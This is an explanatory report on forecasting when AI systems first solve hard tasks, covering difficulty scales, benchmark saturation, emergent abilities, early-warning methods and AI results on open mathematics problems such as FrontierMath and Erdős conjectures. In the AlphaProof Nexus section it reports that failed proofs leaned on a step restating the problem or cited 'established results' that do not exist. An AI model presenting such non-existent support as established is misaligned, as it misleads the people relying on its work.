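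In principle, a failed search gives a lower bound on Kt. If universal search has run for 2^50 steps and found nothing, Kt must be more than about 50 bits. A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second for a century would only raise the bound to about 91 bits. The median item in the C-test has a Kt of 101, and most of the strongest systems can solve items at that level. The two figures refer to different machines, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that even an enormous failed search would reveal little about how hard a serious conjecture is.

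The certified items also differ in kind from much of mathematics and engineering, which remains hard even for someone who knows the general approach. An item is certified only if a small model can follow its rule once it has the hint, so all the certified items are hard to figure out but fairly easy to carry out. Hernández-Orallo presents sequences as a first step and suggests small games as a possible next one.

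The method might be able to grade theorems after people have proved them, by measuring how much of a hint a small model needs to reconstruct the proof. But a model trained after the proof appeared may have memorised it, and then the measured hardness would be close to zero. The test would need a model whose training data ended before the proof was published.

### Marking tasks by their demands

A less exact approach can cover almost any kind of task. A marker reads the task and judges what it demands of whoever attempts it, rather than calculating hardness from a solution. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 rubrics for this. Each describes levels from 0 (no demand) to "5+", with three example tasks per level.

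Eleven of the rubrics cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and identifying relevant information. Five cover areas of knowledge, from everyday life to the formal sciences. Another covers how unusual the task is, since a system may have memorised a familiar one. The last, called volume, depends on the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need for the task. A separate rating records how hard it is to get the right answer by guessing.

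Separate scores distinguish a task's length from its difficulty, which a measure of human hours cannot do. Ten simple additions that must all be right have a higher volume than one addition but demand the same level of quantitative reasoning. In one psychology test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and a child has to predict where Sally will look for it. This test might get a 4 for modelling other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

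GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, gave 289,944 marks to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check these marks, Zhou and colleagues had five people mark a sample, discuss their disagreements and settle on a common mark. The rank correlation between the agreed marks and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 across the rubrics.

A system's ability on one scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. Unlike an estimate from item response theory, this figure doesn't depend on which other systems took the test. It also shouldn't change much if the benchmark gets harder. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would cut Llama's average score on these questions from 62% to below 40%, but its success rate at each level would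 stay the same.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple statistical model to predict from the marks alone which questions each of 15 AI systems would answer correctly. They scored its predictions by AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Questions to predict | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from entirely new tasks | 0.81 |
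| Questions from entirely new benchmarks | 0.75 |

A fine-tuned language model that read the questions themselves did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones, so the marks seem to capture something general about difficulty. However, part of the 0.84 probably comes from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, as it did in Krsteski and Meyer's data.

Unlike results from existing systems, the marks can differ between two tasks that every system has failed, so a marker could at least guess which of them AI will solve first. The study provides little evidence on whether such guesses are any good, because it had too few very hard questions. The best systems still succeeded fairly often at level 5, and the predictions got worse on new benchmarks, mainly for reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues describe the scales as open-ended, and future versions could add levels 6, 7 and 8.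 In the version they tested, a very hard exam question and a famous conjecture could both get 5+.

### Levels tied to the world's population

Higher levels would need a definition, and Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose one based on the share of the world's population that could do the task:

level = −log_B(share of people who succeed)

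If the base B is 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in 1,000 at level 3 and one in 100,000 at level 5. Zhou's group had used a similar rule of thumb, with a base of 10 for every scale. Romero and colleagues estimate a separate base for each scale, so that level 4 in logical reasoning and level 4 in social-science knowledge can be equally rare.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so they start from published results of school assessments and reasoning tests, including the international PISA and TIMSS studies. They give a language model the question, a description of the people who took the test and the share who got it right. The model then estimates the share of people worldwide who would answer correctly, allowing for factors such as age, access to education and how much people forget after leaving school.

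To validate this, Romero and colleagues used the results of one part of a sample to predict the results of the full sample, and reported low errors for their best prompts. This check is sensible, but it only covers groups that took the tests, so it can't show whether the model is right about the billions of people unlike any of those groups. Rare abilities are also hard to measure. If one person in 100,000 can answer a question, a study needs about a million participants to observe ten successes, so the upper levels will mostly be extrapolated.

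With a base of 10, the scale also stops at about 9.9, where only one person in eight billion can solve the problem. For an open problem, the share of people who can currently solve it is zero, so the formula gives an infinite level.

### Can a marker judge a problem it cannot solve?

These scales depend heavily on language models' judgement, and GPT-4o's in particular. *Scales++* (2025), a method for choosing small but informative sets of test questions, also uses GPT-4o to apply the rubrics. If a model overlooks the difficulty of some kind of task, it may give that task a low difficulty score and then fail it, and related models may do the same.

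In Zhou's study, GPT-4o marked the questions and was also one of the 15 systems tested. Its performance was the easiest to predict, with an AUC of 0.88. This is probably not because the marks reflect GPT-4o's own idea of difficulty, since two other methods that read the questions and used none of the marks also predicted GPT-4o's performance best.

Agreement with five people is also weaker evidence than it seems. Zhou and colleagues point out that the levels have no ground truth and that people's marks are not a gold standard. High agreement shows that people and GPT-4o understand the rubrics similarly, but they could all underestimate the same task. The predictions are a better test because they compare the marks with systems' results. However, all of those tasks had known answers, and at least some systems could solve most of them.

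Fermat's Last Theorem shows what can go wrong beyond that range. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Someone marking it in 1950 from the statement alone would have found little beyond school algebra. They might still have given it a high mark because so many mathematicians had failed to prove it, but then they would have been judging its history. Wiles's proof relies on deep results about elliptic curves and modular forms, and nobody in 1950 knew that a proof would need them. Marks for today's open problems would also rest on guesses about solutions that nobody has seen, as mathematicians' own ratings do.

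## How suddenly do AI systems go from failing a task to solving it?

One rough measure is a benchmark's lifetime, the time from its release until AI systems match people on it. Hernandez and Brown give lifetimes of 15 years for MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits, 7 years for ImageNet, and 9 months for GLUE, a 2018 set of language-understanding tests. Meta AI's *Dynabench Rethinking AI Benchmarking* counts about 18 years, six years and one year for the same three. According to Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, SuperGLUE, the intended longer-lasting replacement for GLUE, saturated even faster. (A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them.)

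These lifetimes contain little information about first successes. Programs could already read the great majority of MNIST's digits when it came out, so researchers spent most of its 15 years eliminating the last few errors. Recent benchmarks on which AI systems initially scored near zero are more informative.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best score was about 5% (two or three of the 50 problems) when the set launched in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had since reached 97.6%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that the best model available at its release in March 2026 scored 0.5%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

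The test also changed, but the corrections can explain only a small part of the rise. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If correct answers had been marked wrong on 42% of the original Tier 4 problems, a perfect system would have scored 58%, and the 5% score would correspond to about 9% on a test without these errors.

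The test setup made a much larger difference on ARC-AGI-3. A harness is the software that presents the puzzles to a model and carries out its moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that is the same for every company's models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context (the text it has in view). This 37-point difference is larger than the rise in the best standard score between July and September. The fair comparison with March's 0.5% is 62.7%, because nobody has shown what the March models would have scored with a harness tailored to them.

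Progress was steadier than the percentages suggest, even though the best score went from 0.5% to 30% in four months. If we treat the scores as success rates, the odds of success rose about 86-fold between March and July, or roughly threefold a month. They then rose about fourfold in the six weeks to 3 September, which is again close to threefold a month. The best score therefore rose at a nearly constant rate on the kind of scale used in item response theory, though three data points could line up like this by chance.

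Averages can also make progress look smoother than it is. Hernandez and Brown say this partly explains the steady trend in Bixby's solver tests, which combined many problems of varying difficulty. A single problem may go from unsolved to easy in one release while the average hardly moves.

### How common is saturation?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 had high or very high saturation. Their index compares the best score on a benchmark with the fifth best:

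R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation = exp(−R²)

When the gap between the scores is small compared with the statistical noise, the index is close to 1. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high.

The count of 29 depends a lot on how they estimate the noise. They treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n, because otherwise a few enormous benchmarks would dominate the results. If the best model scores 90% on a 10,000-question test and the fifth best scores 88%, their method gives an index of 0.82, while the usual standard error would give almost zero. When they switched to the usual standard error, the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

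The index can also be the same for a benchmark that AI has nearly finished and one it has barely started. On a 100-question test where the best model scores 2% and the fifth best scores 0%, the index is again 0.82. Akhtar and colleagues call this low-scoring case stagnation, and note that such a benchmark can become informative again after a major advance such as reasoning models. They acknowledge that the two cases are often hard to separate in practice. Some plateaus come from flaws in the test itself, and Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified had tests that rejected working solutions.

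Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. The true effect of age may be larger, because the study left out benchmarks without up-to-date leaderboards, and researchers have little reason to keep testing models on a benchmark that no longer distinguishes between them.

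Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, as one would expect if noise hides small differences. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did this. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to stay unsaturated for longer, and Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as an example of one that had done so despite long exposure. By July 2026, however, the ARC Prize Foundation had verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original version of ARC-AGI.

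### Do abilities appear abruptly as models grow?

Benchmark gains over time reflect better training methods and tools as well as larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) looks at scale more directly. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Plotted against training compute, performance stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance.

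Arithmetic is one of the examples Wei and colleagues give. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of two- and three-digit sums until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 operations of training compute. LaMDA, a family of Google models, needed about 10^23 operations. The threshold therefore depends on the model family as well as the task, and Wei and colleagues expect better training data to lower it.

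People can easily misread why a model fails a task. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

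PaLM failed the test at 62 billion parameters and passed it at 540 billion, with about ten times as much compute. These plots include no model in between, so we can't tell from them whether performance rose suddenly or gradually.

### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that much of the abruptness comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task has L steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and errors are independent. The chance of getting every step right is then p^L. For 20 steps, this gives the following results.

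| Success rate per step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 0.80 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

Scores would improve steadily on a test that gives credit for each step, but on a test that counts only perfect answers, they would barely rise until the model got 80% of steps right, and then climb steeply. Early progress is even harder to see on a small test. With 50 such tasks, a model that gets 80% of steps right has a 56% chance of solving none of them.

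Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly from the smallest model to the largest. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also reviewed abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests. Over 92% of these appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only when the model rates the right option as most likely. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those rules. The results from LaMDA are stronger evidence, because its jumps under the second rule disappeared when they scored the same outputs by the probability the model gave to each option.

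So smooth improvement can produce a jump in the score, but the jump can still matter. A proof with one wrong step is still wrong, and Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure people care about is often all-or-nothing. In the 20-step example, a system with a per-step accuracy of 0.80 needs an average of 87 attempts to get one perfect answer, and a system at 0.95 needs about three.

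The formula also doesn't predict when a model will get from 0.80 to 0.95. Wei and colleagues had already found, on six BIG-Bench tasks, that models' loss on the correct answers improved while their scores stayed near chance. They could not use the improvement to predict the scale at which the scores would rise, and they regarded scoring as "at best an incomplete explanation" of the rise.

Some thresholds remain even with gradual scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice tests, C-Eval and the 57-subject MMLU, began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. This was true whether performance was measured by accuracy or by the probability of the right answer. Snell and colleagues found the same on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Scoring therefore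 explains some of the jumps, and perhaps most of those on BIG-Bench, but not all of them.

*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) offers another explanation for why average accuracy can stay flat at first. As models grow, they get better at easy questions, then worse, then better again, while on hard questions they first get worse and then better. Early on, the two patterns cancel out. If accuracy on the easy half of a test goes from 30% to 40% while accuracy on the hard half goes from 20% to 10%, the average stays at 25%. The average starts to climb when accuracy on the easy questions begins to rise again. In such a case, researchers could predict the climb by splitting the questions by difficulty, and Wu and Lo propose a forecasting method based on this.

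A few abilities may also involve a real reorganisation inside the model. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several measures that can vary gradually, including word length and variety of vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. The scoring argument would not predict this. It is unknown whether frontier models change in the same way.

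### Can anyone see a first success coming?

If an ability builds up before it shows in test scores, a sensitive enough measurement should detect it early. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had models attempt each task until they succeeded once or twice, up to about 100,000 attempts. One success after 50,000 attempts gives an estimated success rate of 0.002%, where an ordinary test would show zero.

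From the scaling law for loss, they derived a law for the success rate P of a model with N parameters:

P = exp(−c × N^(−a))

Here c and a are constants for the task. The law implies that each tenfold increase in model size shrinks −ln P by the same factor. Suppose a model succeeds 0.001% of the time and one ten times larger succeeds 0.1% of the time. Then −ln P has fallen from 11.5 to 6.9, which is 0.6 times its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases should bring the success rate to 1.6% and then about 8%.

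Hu and colleagues used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the results of one with 2.4 billion. On a coding test called HumanEval, they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. This was the most accurate of their four predictions, and the others missed by about 2%, 3% and 19% of the true value. The predictions also extended only to a model that used about 2.6 times as much training compute as the next largest, since training data was scaled in proportion to model size.

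The method failed on eight unusual pattern-learning tasks. On three, the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts. On the other five, success rates rose faster than the law predicts. Hu and colleagues could fit these curves afterwards but don't claim they can predict them. The acceleration cannot be explained by tasks having many steps. Hu and colleagues prove that if success on each step follows the law, success on the whole task grows more slowly than the law predicts, because the hardest step increasingly limits it.

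They suggest instead that a model may contain several internal ways of doing a task. One method could produce all the early successes but improve slowly, while another starts out worse but improves faster and eventually overtakes it. Forecasts based on the early successes would then be too low. The evidence for this is weak, since a curve that assumes two methods has more adjustable parameters and should fit better even if the idea is wrong.

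Snell and colleagues predict when a model will start to beat chance at a task by making the ability appear sooner, rather than by looking for rarer successes. They do this by finetuning, which means training an already trained model further on examples of one task. They found that a finetuned model starts to beat chance earlier in its general training than a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt, and that more finetuning data moves this threshold earlier still. They finetuned a 3-billion-parameter model at many stages of its training, using different amounts of data, and fitted a curve to how the threshold moved. Extending the curve back to just a few examples predicts the threshold for a model without finetuning.

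They checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the largest lead at which a prediction succeeded, and the equivalent time if training compute grew fivefold a year, the rate Bengio and colleagues report for the biggest models.

| Task | Lead in training compute | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 10 months |
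| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 5 months |

The real warning time would be shorter, because better algorithms also bring the threshold closer. Larger models were known to manage all four tasks, so the experiment can't show how often the method would give a false alarm on a task that models remain unable to do. Snell and colleagues made one forecast without knowing the result, for a difficult set of programming problems called APPS. Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved 0.16% of the problems, and they predicted a threshold of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this with.

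*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extends these ideas to behaviours too rare to show up in ordinary tests. It estimates how likely each of many prompts is to produce a given behaviour, then bases its forecast on the highest of these probabilities. This helps forecast rare outputs from an existing model, but not what a larger model will be able to do.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when an ability will appear during a single training run from an internal change that comes before it. The prediction rule was fixed in advance, then tested on two new kinds of small model. The ability appeared within the predicted range in all 10 runs for one kind and 9 of 10 for the other, with no false alarms. A comparison rule based on training loss ranked the runs almost perfectly but gave a median warning of only 50 training steps.

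Those are impressive results for a preregistered test, but the method only works for abilities whose internal precursor researchers already understand, and nobody knows what the precursor would be for most abilities that matter at the frontier. Even when they do understand it, a simple version of the rule can fail: it gave false alarms in all ten runs of a setting designed to fool it.

All these methods are harder to apply to an open problem, because finetuning needs worked examples of the task, and counting rare successes needs a reliable way to check answers and at least one success.

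Progress can be quick once a system succeeds occasionally. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a gap between the success rate for a single attempt and the rate for at least one success in many attempts reveals solutions that a system can find, but not consistently. Developers can then make these solutions more common with reinforcement finetuning, which rewards successful attempts. The success rate on a task could therefore rise from 1% to a high level without a larger model, and faster than a trend in training compute would suggest.

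### Does extrapolation fail before the first success?

In the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolating past performance often works for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence. For tasks that it cannot do at all, or does very poorly, he recommends reasoning instead from what the task should require, such as computation, training data and feedback. He expects most of AI's future economic gains to come from tasks that it cannot yet do, so he thinks people who only extrapolate will greatly underestimate those gains.

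Erdil's clearest example is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the roughly 20% of tasks that are exposed to language models and assumes that automating 23% of those would be worth the cost. That means 4.6% of all tasks become about 15% cheaper, which gives a gain of roughly 0.8% by Erdil's simplified arithmetic. Because the 20% is fixed at the start, a task that becomes solvable during the ten years adds nothing to the estimate. If the exposed share rose to 60% and nothing else changed, the gain would be about 2.4%.

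Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which shows that a certain amount of computation is enough for any mental task people can do. He puts this at about 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 over the first 30 years of life. AI developers already have that much computation, but they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution used at most 10^45 operations to find one. Developers have probably used 10^26 to 10^30 so far, and Erdil assumes the computation needed to find another is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between that total and 10^45. If the total grows 1,000-fold by 2030, it will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a 16% to 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% for model uncertainty, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm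 with more computation.

The evidence supports his distinction fairly well. Snell and colleagues contrast their best lead of about fourfold with OpenAI's 1,000-fold lead for GPT-4, which was on tasks where smaller models already had some success. At fivefold growth a year, forecasters would have less than a year of warning before a first success, but more than four years of warning for improvements after it. ARC-AGI-3 also fits, since the best score in March 2026 was 0.5%, which gave forecasters almost nothing to extrapolate from.

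Whether AI can do a task at all depends on how thoroughly one tests it. Hu and colleagues found success rates of around one in 100,000 where an ordinary test would have shown zero, and for some tasks they could extrapolate from those rates. Erdil's main complaint about extrapolators is that they picture future AI as a better version of present AI, perhaps with some related tasks added. Extrapolating METR's time-horizon trend does give predictions about tasks too long for current systems, though mostly tasks of similar kinds.

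Reasoning from the brain has a much thinner track record than extrapolation. Erdil points to extrapolators who were wrong, including Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, whose influential 2013 economics paper assumed that programmers would have to write explicit rules for whatever computers did. His most famous example of reasoning from the brain is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, and that date has not arrived. Choosing failed extrapolations in hindsight does not show that reasoning from the brain would have done better.

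Erdil expects AI to reach human level sooner in scientific reasoning than in perception and movement, because humans have had much less time to evolve efficient algorithms for science. The rise in FrontierMath scores is consistent with this. ARC-AGI-3 fits less well, because people find its puzzles easy but AI scores still rose from almost zero to 62.7% in about six months. Neither benchmark tests physical skills, so this is weak evidence either way.

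His method gives a probability for human-level AI as a whole, and getting a date for a particular task would take much more work. It also relies on people being able to do the task. If nobody has proved a conjecture yet, there is no example of a human brain doing so from which to estimate how much computation is enough.

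## How fast are open mathematical problems being solved?

Mathematics is probably the best place to look for newly solvable problems. Mathematicians keep lists of open problems, often with the year each was posed, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check a solution without an answer key. An AI system also can't have memorised a proof that nobody has written yet. But the lists usually don't record failed attempts, and measuring how fast problems are solved requires counting those that stayed open as well as those that were solved.

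### The record before AI

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a small study by the research group AI Impacts. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and, if it had been resolved, when. It updated the list in 2020.

The conjectures still open in 2020 are censored observations, and dropping them would make conjectures look quicker to solve than they are. AI Impacts therefore used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts every conjecture until it is solved or its record ends. Suppose mathematicians solved three of five conjectures, after 10, 40 and 100 years, and the other two are still open after 20 and 60 years. At year 10, one of the five is solved, so 80% remain unsolved. Only three conjectures have records that reach year 40, and one of those is solved then, so the unsolved share becomes 80% × 2/3,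 or 53%. Only one conjecture has a record that reaches year 100, and it is solved then, so the share drops to zero.

AI Impacts' curve is close to an exponential with a half-life of 117 years:

share still open after t years = 2^(−t / 117)

In this model, each open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being solved in any given year, regardless of its age. Half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years, and a quarter after 234.

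Bergal gives several reasons to distrust the half-life estimate. People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make the half-life look too short. Other conjectures may be famous because they went unsolved for so long, which would make it look too long. Few data points cover the last hundred years. The fit also assumes a constant rate of solution, although far more people work on mathematics now than in 1800.

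### Problems with a rating attached

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. This distinguishes it from Tier 4, one of the four tiers defined in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. The pilot version described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* had 14 problems, and the collection grew to 50 in July 2026. The mathematicians who contribute problems rate in advance how much a solution would matter.

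| Tier | Meaning | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least 10 years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it | Construct graphs that prove a bound on certain Ramsey numbers |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy if their typical work solved such problems | Construct surfaces of a certain type with arbitrarily many singular points |
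| Major advance | A typical researcher in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note | Find a polynomial with a symmetry group called M23 |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know | Find a method to tell whether changing one crossing can undo a knot |

The contributors also estimated how many mathematicians had made serious attempts, with answers from 2–4 to 50–100. They then guessed how long the best-suited mathematician, working full time, would need for a 50% chance of success, with answers from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. These guesses measure hardness in human time, but the times are estimated rather than recorded, and the contributors generally stressed that their guesses might be no better than noise.

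Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. A program can quickly check whether a given polynomial has the symmetry group M23, for example, but no known search could find one. Requiring a verifier limits the collection to problems that ask for a concrete object or algorithm, and AI may be unusually good at those. A verifier also can't confirm that no such object exists. Based on rough guesses about each problem, Epoch AI thinks that at least 10% and probably less than 40% have no solution of the required form, so a perfect score is unlikely.

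The first AI solution came in March 2026. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, to solve a problem from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Brian had rated it moderately interesting and still thought so afterwards. Epoch AI then found that three other models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, could solve it at least some of the time. Earlier models had shown little promise on the pilot problems, although Epoch AI had only prompted them in a simple way, so the problem may have become solvable for several companies' models at about the same time. (At seven years old, the conjecture was too young for the definition in the table, which Epoch AI published later.)

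Credit soon became harder to assign. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a team solved the M23 problem in August with help from AI. One member said it would probably be impossible to clearly separate the human reasoning from the AI's. At the time, Epoch AI credited AI only with problems it had solved autonomously, so it credited this one to humans. A day later it provisionally credited AI with a problem about Hadamard matrices that three people and Claude had solved together. On 16 September it introduced a third label, "human + AI", for solutions in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and relabelled several problems. It suggests counting "human + AI" solutions as AI solutions when an analysis has only two categories. A count of AI solutions from early September may therefore differ from one made a few weeks later, even if nobody solved a problem in between.

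The list has also changed. In March Epoch AI removed a problem because a solution would not be publishable in its own right, and the problem's page describes an AI-generated solution. In July it removed two more, including the knot problem, because their verifiers might not recognise correct solutions, and another because in hindsight it was not notable enough.

### Running one system on every problem

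These collections show what AI can sometimes do, but estimating a success rate requires running the same system on a whole list of problems and reporting every failure. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with a system called AlphaProof Nexus in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026). Their Erdős problems came from an online catalogue kept by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Volunteers and researchers had translated some of it into Lean, and the team ran the system on all 353 Lean statements available at the time.

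In AlphaProof Nexus, copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro write proof sketches, which are Lean files that may contain gaps. They can send a gap to AlphaProof, a specialised theorem prover, which may prove the missing step, disprove it or fail. A cheaper model ranks the sketches by how promising they look, and the better ones become starting points for further attempts. The search ends when Lean accepts a proof without gaps, or after 3,000 rounds. It succeeded on 9 of the 353 statements, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. The nine were posed between 1970 and 1996.

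A much simpler version, in which the language model just worked with Lean's error messages, later solved the same nine problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones. Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the versions only on those nine, so the comparison doesn't show whether the simpler one could solve any others. When they examined failures, they often found that the system's proof depended on one unproved step that restated the problem. In other cases, it had relied on "established results" that did not exist.

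*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that the nine statements belong to only seven numbered problems, because the Lean collection includes parts and variants. The system unambiguously resolved four of the seven. Two remain open, and the answer to the last depends on what Erdős meant by "density".

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and proved 44, or 9%. Google's Gemini had selected the conjectures and translated them into Lean. It was instructed to choose problems that were interesting and suited to automated proof but not famous. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same 492 conjectures to general-purpose models with a few basic tools and at most $50 per conjecture. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them, or 30%. With $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random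 sample of 100.

One of the solved conjectures, from 2025, is that when 1², 2², 3², …, n² are each divided by n, the remainders never add up to more than (n² − 1)/2. For n = 5, the remainders are 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 10, and the limit is 12. An AI system proved the conjecture for every n at a cost of $86.

The share solved rose from 9% to 30% in about three months, at what Adamczewski describes as a similar cost. This comparison is useful for modelling progress because the problems were the same and the spending was similar, although the software around the models also changed. Opus 4.8's successful attempts cost $10 on average. If each of its 345 failures used the full $50, the cost per solution was closer to $127. Spending ten times as much raised the share solved by roughly ten percentage points, with no clear sign of levelling off, so a larger budget alone may be enough to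 solve a fair number of the unsolved conjectures.

Most of these problems had probably also received little attention, according to Adamczewski. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the problems, and for 47% the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no references.

### Sixty-eight problems that people had tried

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, is meant to exclude neglected problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Bloom's catalogue then contained 1,217 problems, 652 of them open. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. One was the unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane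 can be one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that an unreleased model disproved it in May.

Each system gets one attempt per conjecture, with a $300 budget and 72 hours of working time, and must produce a complete proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures in the official run. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra also disproved problem 1 during that run, but OpenAI had not yet published its prices, and the attempt turned out to have cost $405. This was over the limit, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score.

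They then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups, and found solutions to five conjectures in all.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

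Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is about sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. In the best earlier construction, the fraction was about 0.22. Astra showed that it can be as small as one likes if n is large enough.

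Problems 74 and 126 come close to the strict definition of a newly solvable problem. Four other models failed on both in the official run, while Astra solved them in all ten of its attempts. The other models had only one attempt at each problem, so some of them might have succeeded with more attempts.

Astra's attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. On 56 of the other 63 conjectures, all 172 completed attempts failed, about three per conjecture. Three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63% per attempt, so Astra may be able to solve some of these conjectures too.

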